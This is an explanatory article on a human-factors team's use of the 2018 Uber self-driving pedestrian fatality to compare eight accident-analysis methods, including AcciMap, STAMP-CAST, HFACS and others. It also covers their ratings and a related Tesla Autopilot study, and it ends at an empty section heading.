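# Neville Stanton and colleagues' systems analysis of the 2018 Uber self-driving pedestrian fatality

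## What happened in Tempe, and why did Stanton's team analyse it?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Neville Stanton, professor of human factors engineering at the University of Southampton, and three colleagues, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Maggie Stanton, then used the crash to compare eight methods of accident analysis, looking for one to use in investigating road collisions in the UK. They recommended AcciMap, a chart of the decisions, actions and events behind an accident. The chart arranges these by level, from equipment up to international bodies, and uses arrows to show influence. Human factors is the study of how people perform in the systems they work in, so the team treated the crash as the product of a sociotechnical system, which includes people, organisations, rules and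 equipment.

### The crash

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). The system consisted of cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with pulses of infrared light), a computer and Uber's software. The only person on board was Rafaela Vasquez, 44, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the automation and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, calls this role "vehicle operator".

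The outline comes from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. Vasquez left Uber's garage at 9:14 p.m. to drive an established test route, and the ADS had control of the car from 9:39. At about 9:58, on its second loop of the route, the car was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand through lane. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. The nearest crosswalk was about 360 feet (110 metres) further north, and signs on the central median warned pedestrians to use it. The right front of the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg died, and Vasquez was unhurt.

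The car's radar and lidar registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had not enabled emergency braking during automated driving because it wanted to avoid erratic behaviour, and it had not designed the system to alert the safety driver. Vasquez turned the steering wheel less than a second before the collision and began braking less than a second after it.

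When Stanton's team wrote their analysis, there was still a dispute about what Vasquez had been doing in the minutes before the crash. Tempe police alleged that a television programme had been streaming on her phone. Vasquez disputed this, and told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the ADS display and had used neither of her phones until she called 911. The NTSB did not conclude that her phone had distracted her until its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which it adopted that November.

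### A method for British roads

The NTSB investigates road crashes as well as aviation, rail, shipping and pipeline accidents. Britain had separate investigation branches for air, sea and rail but none for roads, where about 1,700 people died each year. Stanton (2019) reports in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* that this figure had hardly changed in a decade. For comparison, the report lists nine maritime deaths in 2017, 85 aviation deaths over five years, and 36 deaths among the general public on the railways in 2017, excluding known and suspected suicides.

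Stanton read the low numbers elsewhere as evidence that the investigation branches had achieved something. The raw counts only weakly support that, because they don't account for how much more people travel by road. In *RACF receives £500,000 to pilot new analysis of collisions*, published by the RAC Foundation, a British transport policy and research charity, its director, Steve Gooding, pointed to another difference. The existing branches mostly serve established industries with closed networks, whereas on the roads millions of individual drivers make tens of millions of trips a day. Gooding concluded that copying any existing model would not work, and that nobody could investigate every crash in detail.

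British police forces did investigate the most serious crashes, but the RAC Foundation said their priority was to identify criminal culpability and bring individuals to account. An investigation branch instead looks for lessons. The NTSB, for example, does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars litigants from using its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

In June 2018 the government announced a grant of £480,000 to the RAC Foundation for a trial of new ways to investigate road collisions. Much of the money was for extra civilian staff in several police forces, who would collate collision data and examine selected cases in depth. The RAC Foundation's *Crash Investigation Funding Announcement Q & A* states that the grant did not pay for a new investigation branch. The three-year project was meant to test whether there was a business case for putting more resources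 into learning from crashes. Its analysts needed a common framework, and after a competitive tender the Foundation commissioned Stanton to advise on one.

The Foundation published the report in March 2019. Stanton was the only named author and thanked the other three for their help. *Safety Science* published a reworked version in December 2019, with all four as authors. According to the *RCIP Feasibility Study* (2019), the Foundation had selected AcciMap by July 2019 for a small trial by analysts in three police forces, so the recommendation had a practical effect before the journal paper appeared.

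Britain still had no roads branch in the summer of 2026. The government proposed one in 2022, scaled the plan back in 2024, and revived it in its *Road Safety Strategy* in January 2026. The branch would study patterns across many collisions rather than individual incidents. When the trade magazine Highways asked for a launch date, the Department for Transport could not give one. There were 1,538 reported road deaths in 2025.

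Stanton, Salmon and colleagues used an American crash involving an experimental car to choose a method for analysing collisions on British roads. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, the journal version, they explain that the method had to work for both manual and automated vehicles. They also judged that the collision closely resembled those in which conventional cars hit pedestrians and cyclists. That comparison is reasonable for the road scene, in which a car hit someone crossing at night, away from a crosswalk. It is less obviously true of the circumstances that led to the crash, because an ordinary driver has no employer's test programme, software team or monitoring task. The team did not also try the eight methods on a crash involving a manually driven car, so the case for using any of them on ordinary collisions depends on this resemblance and on earlier studies.

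### The systems view of accidents

Early accident researchers looked for a faulty part, often a person. In 1919 Greenwood and Woods studied whether some workers were prone to accidents. In Heinrich's Domino Model of 1931, an accident was a chain of events, each causing the next, so a well-placed barrier would stop it. Stanton and colleagues say that researchers using these models blamed individuals and searched for a root cause. From the 1960s technology and work grew more complex, and official inquiries into major disasters found influences well beyond the people at the scene. Researchers gradually widened their focus from workers to organisations, and then to regulators and governments.

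Stanton's team adopted a version of this view from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) starts by observing that people at work almost never follow rules to the letter. The person writing an instruction cannot foresee every local circumstance and usually considers one task in isolation, while the worker has several to handle at once. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice. Rasmussen was not surprised that accident reviews named "human error" as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and he thought the label did little to help anyone design a safer system.

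Rasmussen instead described how work drifts towards accidents. Managers push for lower cost and workers look for less effort, and these pressures move everyday practice towards the edge of what is safe. Having several defences can hide the drift, because breaching one of them has no visible effect at the time. In Rasmussen's example, the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people responsible for ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and running the vessel had each made economies that were sensible locally, but none of them could see how the economies combined. An ordinary variation in one person's behaviour can then set off the accident. Rasmussen argued that without that trigger, another would very likely have set it off later.

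That last claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun a disaster without its trigger. Rasmussen supports it with court reports on a handful of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. The weaker claim, that removing one trigger leaves the dangerous conditions in place, needs much less evidence and is enough to justify looking beyond the driver.

Rasmussen treated safety as a problem of control spread over several levels of society. Laws, rules and plans pass downwards, and each level interprets them for its own circumstances. Reports about what is actually happening have to pass back up, since nobody can control a process without knowing its state. The 1997 paper contains a worked AcciMap of a road accident, in which a tanker lorry ran into a ditch and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. It has six levels. From the bottom up they are:

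- equipment and surroundings, such as the narrow road and the design of the tank
- physical processes and the activities of the people involved, such as the lorry's speed
- company planning, including transport schedules
- local government planning and budgeting, including road maintenance
- regulatory bodies and associations
- government policy and budgeting.

Stanton and colleagues altered this scheme slightly by putting company management and local government on one level and giving technical and operational management its own level. For the Tempe crash, they also added two levels at the top, for national committees and international influences, bringing the total to eight.

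They took from the same framework seven tenets of accident causation, which later served as criteria for scoring the methods. They credit the tenets to Rasmussen and take the wording from a 2015 article by Salmon and Lenné. In plain words:

1. An accident has several contributing factors, and one bad decision or action does not account for it.
2. Many people and organisations contribute through what they decide and do. Road users are only some of them.
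3. The factors interact, and the interaction can produce effects that no single person or component would produce alone.
4. The levels fail to mesh, so that what happens at one level is out of step with what happens above and below it.
5. Communication and feedback between the levels are poor or missing.
6. Practice drifts over time from safe to unsafe, at several levels, under pressures such as money and limited resources.
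7. Several triggering events come together. Each would be unlikely to do much harm by itself, and the combination can be catastrophic.

The sixth tenet is the closest to Rasmussen's own argument. The seventh is harder to reconcile with it, because Rasmussen attributed the great disasters to systematic drift under commercial pressure, not to a coincidence of independent failures. The seventh tenet and Rasmussen's argument are compatible if the triggering events share a background, such as the same race to get a product to market.

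A systems analysis does not excuse the person at the wheel. An AcciMap has a level for what drivers and pedestrians do, and the analyst fills it in along with the others. The analyst also examines what made that behaviour likely and who else could have prevented the harm.

### The evidence and the eight methods

The team's main official source was the NTSB's four-page preliminary report. The agency released it on 24 May 2018 without establishing a probable cause, as Fortune (2018) reported. The Eno Center for Transportation, a transport policy organisation, observed in *Three Takeaways from NTSB's Preliminary Report* (2018) that the report left many questions unanswered. For the rest, the team relied on a timeline from the Arizona news site azcentral and news articles from the Guardian, the BBC and CityLab.

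The preliminary report describes in detail the last six seconds before the collision, the layout of the road and the state of the ADS. It doesn't cover how Uber trained its safety drivers, how long their shifts were, why the company had moved its testing from California to Arizona, or what Arizona's governor had done to attract it. The team had to rely on journalists for this information, so its evidence was weakest on company management and government, the levels where a systems analysis has most to add.

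The team's account also departs in two places from the official evidence it did have. Stanton and colleagues write that there was no roadway lighting. The NTSB recorded that lighting was present, although Herzberg crossed in a section that it did not directly illuminate. The team also conflates two braking systems. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, into the car as part of a package called City Safety. Uber's ADS had its own emergency braking function. The preliminary report describes the two separately, and both were off while the ADS was driving. Stanton and colleagues write that the automation "activated the AEB", which failed to respond because Uber's engineers had disabled it. In fact, Uber's own software determined that hard braking was needed, but Uber had designed the ADS not to apply it. The distinction affects what Uber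 should have changed, because switching Volvo's system back on and letting the ADS brake hard are separate remedies.

Stanton warned readers that details might change as the investigation went on, but said this was unlikely to affect the comparison of methods, which was the purpose of the exercise. That is a fair defence of the comparison, because details such as the street lighting in Tempe do not affect whether a method has a place for regulators or how long an analyst needs to learn it. The defence does not cover the diagrams as an account of why Herzberg died, and readers who use them that way would need to check them against the final report.

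The eight methods were AcciMap, Bow-Tie, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork – Broken Links (EAST-BL), Fault Tree Analysis, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS), STAMP-CAST and Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP). The two publications give different reasons for including four of them. In the March 2019 report, Stanton states that AcciMap, Fault Tree Analysis, HFACS and STAMP-CAST came from the RAC Foundation's call for proposals. In the journal paper, Stanton and colleagues say they chose these four because they were popular in the literature. Both may be true, but only readers of the report learn that the client had listed the eventual winner. The team found EAST-BL and FRAM by reading recent research, and added Bow-Tie and STEP after talking to accident analysts. Stanton is one of the two creators of EAST-BL.

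Stanton's group applied the perceptual cycle model, an account of how expectations guide what a person looks at and does, to the fatal 2016 Tesla crash in a separate study. The model was not among the eight.

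## What did each of the eight methods show?

Stanton and colleagues applied all eight methods to the same crash and the same evidence. Some analyses cover only the car and the road, while the AcciMap and STAMP-CAST analyses extend to governments and international standards bodies. The facts below are those the team had before the final investigation.

### Building the Actor Map and the AcciMap

Stanton (2022), in *Road Collision Investigation Project*, divides the work into four steps. Stanton taught them to the investigators in the British trial in August and November 2019, using the Uber crash as the example. First, the analyst makes an Actor Map, which lists, level by level, the people, organisations and objects that could have played a part in the collision. Next, the analyst works out what each of them did, decided or failed to do beforehand, and charts the answers as the boxes and arrows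 of the AcciMap. Third, the analyst picks out the active failures, which happened close to the crash in time and place, and the latent failures, which created the conditions for it. Finally, the analyst proposes at least one remedy for each failure.

The Actor Map of the Tempe crash has 19 actors on eight levels:

- international influences: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)
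- national committees: the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which writes technical standards for vehicles
- federal and state government: the federal government and the state governments of California and Arizona
- regulatory bodies: the regulators of the two states
- the two management levels (company and local government; technical and operational): Uber, Volvo, urban planners and Uber's engineers
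- driving processes: the safety driver and the pedestrian
- equipment and environment: the automated vehicle, the bicycle, the road, the junction, the median and the signs.

Stanton and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that the analyst chooses which actors to include. Their STAMP-CAST diagram includes Uber's supervisors and the police, but their Actor Map omits both. Leaving out the supervisors is the more serious gap, because they were best placed to notice how safety drivers were behaving.

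The team used the 19 actors to derive 39 decisions, actions and events leading up to the crash. The published AcciMap has 40 boxes, one of them for the collision itself.

### From missing standards to the Arizona tests

The top of the AcciMap shows that neither ISO nor SAE had a technical standard for automated vehicles, so Uber had no guidance on how to design the interface, what level of safety to meet or how to run its tests. Below this, it shows that the law allowed companies to test autonomous vehicles on public roads.

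Five boxes then cover a dispute in California, where Uber had originally planned to test. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Uber to get test permits. Uber did not get them, arguing that it needed none because a driver was present. California's regulators revoked Uber's vehicle registrations, and Uber stopped testing there. According to Stanton and colleagues, the governor of Arizona heard about this and encouraged Uber to continue in Arizona. Other boxes represent the pressures behind these decisions: the economic growth and investment the industry might bring, and the race to release the first fully autonomous vehicle. Uber moved its programme to Arizona, recruited safety drivers, trained them for three weeks and gave them eight-hour shifts, with one person in each car. The chain ends with the start of the test.

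Arizona welcomed Uber publicly. According to 12 News, an Arizona broadcaster, Governor Doug Ducey staged an event at the state Capitol just before Christmas 2016, when a transporter arrived from California with three self-driving Volvos. Ducey told reporters, "We want you to know that Arizona does want Uber." 12 News had also obtained several dozen emails from the governor's office, and reported that Ducey's top aides and Uber executives were already on close terms by then. The Guardian, one of the team's sources, claimed that the emails showed Ducey and Uber collaborating to let the company test in secret. It relied largely on an email from August 2016, four months before the Volvos arrived. If the Guardian is right, Arizona was courting Uber before the company left California, and the AcciMap oversimplifies the sequence of events.

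The team also inferred the governor's motive. In the March 2019 report, Stanton wrote that the decision "may have been" based on expected economic growth. The team changed this to "likely" in the journal version but cited the same five sources.

Stanton's slides for a later talk, *Drivers' Reactions to Automated Vehicles* (Stanton, January 2020), quote an executive order that Ducey issued on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It allowed companies to test fully autonomous vehicles with nobody on board if they submitted a written statement to the state's transport department. Companies that had already begun had 60 days to do so, and Herzberg died within that period. The quoted passage does not cover the car that hit her, because it had a safety driver, so the order is better evidence of Arizona's general attitude than of a step in the events that led to the crash.

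The links in this chain also differ in strength. California's revocation of the registrations was a specific act with a definite result. A missing standard matters only if Uber would have followed one, and Uber had just contested an existing permit rule. Stanton and Salmon (2020), in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, nevertheless describe the broader influences as "necessary for the collision to occur". An AcciMap cannot support that claim, because its arrows stand for influence and the analyst does not have to show that the crash would have been impossible without each factor.

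### From a disabled safety system to a failure to brake

The second chain starts with Uber's engineers, who decided to disable Volvo's City Safety package, including the AEB, because it could brake for obstacles that were not there and make the ride erratic. The consequences appear among the driving processes and the equipment. The safety driver put the car in self-driving mode, and the car detected an object in the road and classified it on the third attempt. The computer determined that emergency braking was necessary, but the AEB could not respond. The system did not alert the safety driver, who intervened too late, and the car hit Herzberg.

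This chain is easier to follow than the first, but in it the team confuses Volvo's AEB with the emergency braking function in Uber's ADS. The NTSB's preliminary report supports two parallel chains. One would run from the decision to disable City Safety to the absence of Volvo's AEB. The other would run from the design of Uber's software, which already has a box on the map, to the software's inability to brake hard. (Uber counted any deceleration above 6.5 metres per second squared as emergency braking.) An AcciMap can show both chains, so the error came from the team's reading of the evidence, not from the method.

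The remaining boxes mostly concern the two people at the scene. The safety driver had to monitor Uber's display and tag events for later review, and was allegedly watching *The Voice*, a talent show, while glancing intermittently at the road. The map links drugs, a brick-paved path on the median, small unlit signs and the location of a homeless shelter to Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The journal version adds that there may have been a strong "desire line" here, a route that people naturally want to take, in which case signs would have had little effect.

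### Two diagrams of causes and a timeline

In Fault Tree Analysis, the analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through its causes. Where several causes had to be present together, an AND gate joins them. Where any one would have been enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. The team was analysing something that had already happened, so it used only AND gates. Three branches meet at the top of its tree:

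- The pedestrian crossed at an inappropriate place. Beneath this are drugs, the median's resemblance to a crossing, the small unlit signs and the direct route to the shelter.
- The AEB failed to activate because Uber's engineers had disabled City Safety.
- The safety driver intervened too late. Beneath this are the phone, the duty to monitor Uber's display and the lack of a warning. Beneath the phone are eight-hour shifts, being alone in the car and automation complacency, which is the decline in a person's monitoring of an automated system that usually works.

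The tree's branches end in ten events. Because every gate is an AND gate, the ten form a single "cut set", a combination of failures that together produce the accident. Read strictly, the tree implies that removing any one of them would have saved Herzberg. That is plausible for the lack of a working AEB, but much less so for her drug use, since a sober person might well have taken the same direct path. In the text, the team says only that these factors were "probably" behind the crossing, an uncertainty that AND gates cannot represent.

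A Bow-Tie diagram puts a hazardous event in the middle, the threats that could lead to it and the defences meant to stop them on the left, and recovery measures and consequences on the right. The team put "failure to detect pedestrian" in the centre and found six threats: an intoxicated pedestrian, the crossing point, the disabled City Safety system, the unlit street, the safety driver's intermittent scanning of the road, and the driver's phone. The defences included police vigilance, headlights, laws on driver distraction, and Uber's training and procedures, and none of them worked. Of the two recovery measures, Uber's object detection eventually identified an obstacle, but Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off. The consequences were the collision, the suspension of Uber's tests and a possible prosecution of the safety driver.

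The choice of central event is awkward because the car's sensors had registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The ADS failed more at responding to her than at detecting her.

Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) produces a timeline with a row for each actor. The analyst places every event in its row, connects related events with arrows, and works backwards from the end to check that nothing is missing. The team's chart has nine rows, including ones for the smartphone, the crossing sign and the AEB. It runs from 9:14 p.m., when the safety driver took the car out of the garage, to about 9:59 p.m., when she called 911. It also draws on police figures showing that she looked down 204 times over 11.8 miles and had her eyes off the road for 6 minutes 47 seconds, more than a quarter of the time.

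STEP is good at showing which events happened at the same time, such as Herzberg standing on the median while the phone was allegedly streaming. But the chart covers only 45 minutes, and the engineers had decided to disable the AEB long before that. The decision therefore appears only as a condition of the car, and the engineers who made it have no row.

### Classes, functions and networks

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS) comes from aviation and builds on James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of a system line up. The analyst sorts failures into ready-made categories. Stanton and colleagues sorted twelve:

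- organisational influences (one): Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme
- supervisory factors (two): "overtasking" of the safety driver, and a failure to identify risky behaviour by drivers when planning the tests
- preconditions for unsafe acts (six): the design of the median, the unlit signs, the disabling of City Safety, the software's misclassification, the pedestrian's intoxication and the safety driver's conflicting tasks
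- unsafe acts (three): the pedestrian's failure to use the crossing, the safety driver's loss of awareness of the road, and the alleged use of the phone.

The claim of overtasking rests on a list of six duties. The safety driver, Vasquez, had to watch the road, the instrument cluster, the car's behaviour and Uber's console, make notes on a tablet, and be ready to take control. But the fault tree also includes repetitive work and complacency, which suggest that she had too little to do. Stanton argues in his slides that highly automated cars generally demand less of their drivers, whose attention shrinks with the demand, so they are slower to step in. Both overload and underload could occur in a job with many assigned duties and long stretches in which nothing happened. Taking duties away would relieve an overloaded driver but could make an underloaded one less attentive. The team had no measurements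 of Vasquez's workload that could show whether she had too much or too little to do.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assumes that people's performance always varies and that ordinary variations can combine to cause an accident. The analyst breaks the system into functions and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control, which shows how the functions depend on one another. The team identified 13 functions and judged that 7 had departed from normal. On the pedestrian's side, these were reading the sign, finding a safe place to cross and checking for traffic. On the car's side, they were classifying obstacles, warning the driver, monitoring the driving environment and controlling the vehicle.

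The result looks more like a list of failures than an account of normal variations adding up. The clearest example is "Warn driver", a function that could not have varied because Uber had not designed the ADS to warn anyone.

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) represents a system as three networks, made up of tasks, information, and the people and objects that exchange that information. The team used the "Broken Nodes" version, which is designed for looking back at events, rather than "Broken Links", which analysts use to look ahead. The team judged 9 of 16 task nodes, 8 of 26 information nodes and 5 of 19 social nodes to be broken, meaning they performed below standard. These fractions depend on how finely the analyst divides the system, so comparing them with FRAM's 7 out of 13 would mean little.

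Only two of the 19 nodes in the "social" network, the safety driver and the pedestrian, are people. The others are things such as the brakes, the lidar and the streaming service Hulu. Uber as an organisation is absent. One of the broken tasks was the car's monitoring of the driver's alertness. The NTSB noted in its preliminary report that Volvo had built such a function into the car, and that it was off whenever the ADS was driving. The network includes the broken task but does not connect it to anyone at Uber.

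### Control and feedback

STAMP-CAST, Nancy Leveson's method, treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety constraints through control and feedback. The analyst draws the hierarchy of controllers, from governments down to the person or software operating the equipment, and checks each level for missing or inadequate controls, poorly executed control actions, and missing feedback. In a second stage, the analyst examines key people in detail, including mistaken beliefs that may have led them to act as they did.

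Stanton and colleagues found failures at every level. There were no international standards for safe vehicle automation, and Volvo had not prevented Uber from disabling City Safety. Federal and state governments had no rules on risk assessment or safe testing, and SAE had no standard for road tests. Local government had built a median that looked like a crossing and put up a small unlit sign saying it was not one. Uber's training did not guard against safety drivers using phones, and nothing stopped its engineers from disabling the AEB. At the lower levels, the pedestrian did not obey the sign, the software misclassified her at first, and the safety driver received no warning.

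The team concluded that the failures were mainly of control rather than feedback. This may partly reflect its sources, since outsiders can easily spot a missing regulation but would need internal records to learn whether reports about safety drivers' behaviour reached Uber's managers. Uber did have a means of getting feedback, because an inward-facing camera recorded the safety driver throughout the trip. It is unclear from the preliminary report whether anyone at the company routinely watched the recordings.

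The table orders the analyses by scope, from those that extend no further than the car to those that include government. It describes what the team produced for this crash, but some of the methods can cover more. For example, other researchers have added a government category to HFACS.

| Method | Safety driver | Software | Uber and its regulators | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | Repeated glances down, late steering | Misclassification, then a call for braking | AEB already off; no regulators | Car and road |
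| FRAM | Poor monitoring and control | Trouble classifying; no warning | AEB off; no regulators | Car and road |
| EAST Broken Nodes | Poor monitoring, late takeover | Trouble classifying; no warning or alertness check | AEB off; no regulators | Car and road |
| Bow-Tie | Phone and intermittent scanning as threats | Obstacle eventually identified, but AEB off | Training, laws and police as failed defences | Mainly car and road |
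| Fault Tree Analysis | Late intervention; phone, display and complacency | No warning | Long solo shifts, AEB disabled; no regulators | Company |
| HFACS | Overtasking, lost awareness, alleged phone use | Misclassification | Uber's failure to identify risks; no regulators | Company |
| AcciMap | Phone, display duties, long solo shifts | Classification at third attempt; no alert | Move to Arizona, AEB disabled, missing standards | Government and international bodies |
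| STAMP-CAST | No braking; inadequate training | Misclassification; no warning | Weak company controls; no testing rules or standards | Government and international bodies |

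## Does the comparison justify choosing AcciMap, and what does AcciMap miss?

Three of the team, Stanton, Salmon and Walker, rated each of the eight methods on four sets of criteria: the levels of the system it covers, the tenets of accident causation it can represent, its methodological soundness, and its practicality. AcciMap came top or joint top on all four. The ratings are reasonable evidence that AcciMap is a quick way to chart a crash from the road up to government, but much weaker evidence that it identifies the right causes.

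### The ratings

Stanton and colleagues used Rasmussen's original six system levels and credited a method with a level if analysts typically cover it or if the method explicitly guides them to it. No method met all seven tenets. AcciMap missed only the drift from safe to unsafe practice, which they explain would require a dynamic model to show.

| Method | Levels (of 6) | Tenets (of 7) | Evidence of reliability and validity | Suitability for road crashes | Ease of use | Application time | Training demand |
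|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | Medium | High | High | Low | Low |
| STAMP-CAST | 6 | 5 | N/A | High | Low | High | Medium |
| EAST | 5 | 5 | N/A | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Fault Tree Analysis | 4 | 5 | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | N/A | High | High | Medium | Low |
| FRAM | 4 | 3 | N/A | Low | Low | High | High |
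| Bow-Tie | 3 | 4 | N/A | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

A method is reliable if it gives the same results on different occasions and with different analysts, and valid if it detects the underlying causes. Reliability and validity share a column because each method received the same rating for both. The team entered "N/A" for five of the eight methods, and says most of the eight have little or no published evidence on either.

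Stanton and colleagues also compared the methods on four other methodological criteria. Only AcciMap rated high for auditability, meaning that a reader can trace the influences through the system. It also rated well for low complexity, and medium for its reliance on subject experts. Its weakness was that it has no built-in scheme for classifying contributory factors, which only HFACS and STAMP-CAST have. On the six practical criteria, AcciMap had the best available rating on all but evidence of practical impact, where Bow-Tie and Fault Tree Analysis rated higher. The team concluded that AcciMap and Fault Tree Analysis were the soundest methods, and that AcciMap was the most practical.

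### How well the ratings support the choice

Two of the four sets of criteria come from Rasmussen, who also originated AcciMap. STAMP-CAST, the only other method to reach all six levels, builds on the same framework. Stanton and colleagues partly acknowledge this overlap, writing that AcciMap's good performance on the tenets is perhaps "no surprise", but they do not say the same about the levels. The overlap is not a problem for anyone who already accepts Rasmussen's theory, but it means that the comparison cannot support the theory, and that a researcher with a different view of accidents might have chosen criteria that favoured another method. Awkwardly, the one tenet AcciMap misses is the closest to Rasmussen's own argument. The team suggests adding causal loop diagrams, which show how feedback changes a system over time, and notes that some STAMP-CAST analysts already use them.

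Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the team's descriptions. Stanton and colleagues write that STEP does not represent workplace, management, regulatory or government factors. That would leave it with two levels at most, yet it scored four. If this is an error, it raises STEP's score and does not threaten AcciMap's lead, but it suggests that the scores are approximate.

The team did not publish weights for the criteria, so readers cannot tell how it ranked the methods on methodological criteria. A rough calculation suggests that the ranking is fragile. Suppose each rating earns one to three points, with three for the most favourable, and a method earns three points if it has a classification scheme and one if it doesn't. AcciMap and HFACS then tie on 16, and Fault Tree Analysis has 14. Doubling the weight of reliability and validity brings all three to 20, and any higher weight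 puts Fault Tree Analysis first. Stanton and colleagues call reliability and validity arguably the most important methodological criteria, which is a reason to give them more weight. These sums treat loose labels as numbers, so they do not show that another method should have won. Fault Tree Analysis would have been a poor choice for this project anyway, because it leaves out the regulators and governments that the RAC Foundation wanted its analysts to consider.

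The raters had 17 to 32 years' experience in human factors, but they were judging their own team's analyses. They published a single rating for each method on each criterion, with no figures on how often they disagreed. No police investigators, the intended users, rated the methods for ease of use. Familiarity may have skewed the ratings, since people who have used a method for years will find it easy. Simple favouritism seems less likely, because Stanton co-created EAST and the team rated it low for both road crashes and practical impact.

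The team wrote that earlier studies of outdoor activities, defence, rail and road freight had also found AcciMap superior. This gives their result some support, but the earlier comparisons typically covered only two or three methods, and Stanton or Salmon led the ones on outdoor activities and defence. Stanton later described the 2015 freight study as a thematic analysis of crash reports, which is not a comparison of methods. The team also acknowledged that AcciMap needed more work, and recommended a classification scheme, a matrix to help analysts link events, a training package, and studies of reliability and validity alongside the training.

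Of the methods compared, only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST suit an investigator who must cover every level from the vehicle to the government, and the choice between them is largely practical. STAMP-CAST gives the analyst more guidance, but AcciMap is quicker to learn and use, which was a sensible reason to prefer it for a small trial with a few newly trained investigators.

Even so, the low rating for application time may be misleading. It may be accurate for drawing the chart, but finding out what regulators and managers did takes much the same work whichever method the analyst uses. The team worked only from published sources, so its experience with the eight methods is weak evidence of how long a full investigation would take.

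### Why the driver looked away

Stanton and colleagues admit that AcciMap does not specifically identify cognitive factors, and that it highlights decisions more than the influences on them. This gap did not lower AcciMap's score, because none of the four sets of criteria covers whether a method can explain why a person acted as they did. The gap shows in the Tempe analyses, where the team's fault tree includes complacency about the automation but its AcciMap has no box for what the safety driver expected the car to do.

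The perceptual cycle model (PCM), which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976, deals with this. In the model, people build mental templates, called schemata, from past experience. A schema creates expectations, which direct where someone looks and what they do. What they then perceive can confirm or revise the schema, and the cycle continues. Someone who has ridden for many hours in a car that drives itself well may come to expect it to cope, so they look at the road less and have fewer chances to notice that they are wrong.

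Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driver error or designer error*, applied the model to a different crash. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Autopilot was on for about 37 minutes of the journey, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It gave seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a sound. Each time, it detected the driver's hands for one to three seconds. The driver took no evasive action.

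The researchers drew one perceptual cycle for what should have happened and another for what they thought did happen. In the first, the driver sees the lorry, notices that the car is not responding, and takes over. In the second, the driver has used a system that usually worked for about nine months, expects it to cope, and so never activates the schema for supervising it. The researchers treated the driver and Autopilot as parts of one system, in which each can make up for what the other fails to notice. On their account, neither was aware enough of the lorry, and a driver who had been watching the road could have compensated for Autopilot's failure.

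The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had found no design defect and, according to Banks and colleagues, attributed the crash to human error. Banks and colleagues argued that "designer error" was a better description, because Autopilot's design allowed the driver to disengage for long periods even though it depended on the driver to monitor it constantly. They borrowed the term from Alphonse Chapanis, who had studied why Second World War pilots retracted the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The NTSB, in its own investigation of the Tesla crash, also criticised the car's method of detecting whether its driver was engaged.

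The warnings support both the driver-error and designer-error explanations. The car repeatedly warned the driver to hold the wheel, so the driver had some reason to know what Tesla expected. But touching the wheel for a few seconds was enough to comply, so the driver could also learn how little was required. Having hands on the wheel is also an imperfect measure of attention. The case for designer error is strong if it means that Tesla could have foreseen this behaviour and made it harder. As a complete explanation, designer error has the same weakness that Banks and colleagues find in "driver error", because it does not explain why the designers made their choices. An AcciMap is better suited to explaining those choices.

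The researchers acknowledge that their diagrams are subjective, rest on inferences from official reports, and cannot be validated. Earlier work by Plant and Stanton supported the model's reliability and validity for pilots' decisions, but that does not establish what one driver, who could no longer be interviewed, was thinking.

The following questions about the Tempe crash are inferences from the Tesla study, and Stanton's team did not answer them in its comparison of the eight methods:

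- How had the ADS behaved around pedestrians on Vasquez's earlier trips, and how often had she needed to intervene?
- Did she know that the ADS would neither brake hard in an emergency nor alert her?
- What did Uber's display show during the six seconds before impact, and would it have prompted her to look up?
- Had anything, such as a near miss or a warning from a supervisor, given her reason to revise her expectations?

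The remedy depends on what Vasquez believed about the car. If she thought it would brake for a pedestrian, Uber needed to explain the system's limits better. If she knew it would not, but had rarely seen it fail, more explanation might have changed little, and a second person in the car or closer supervision would have been more useful. Investigators could ask her, although she had reason to be guarded because she faced possible prosecution.

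An investigator can collect this kind of evidence for an AcciMap. Barrow (2019), in *RAC Foundation RCIP Feasibility Study*, advised the British investigators to ask what people had perceived, which past experiences influenced them, why they made their decisions, and how long they took to react. Barrow also suggested interviewing friends, relatives, employers and colleagues. But an AcciMap doesn't include these questions, so the investigator has to know to ask them.

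### AcciMap in British investigations

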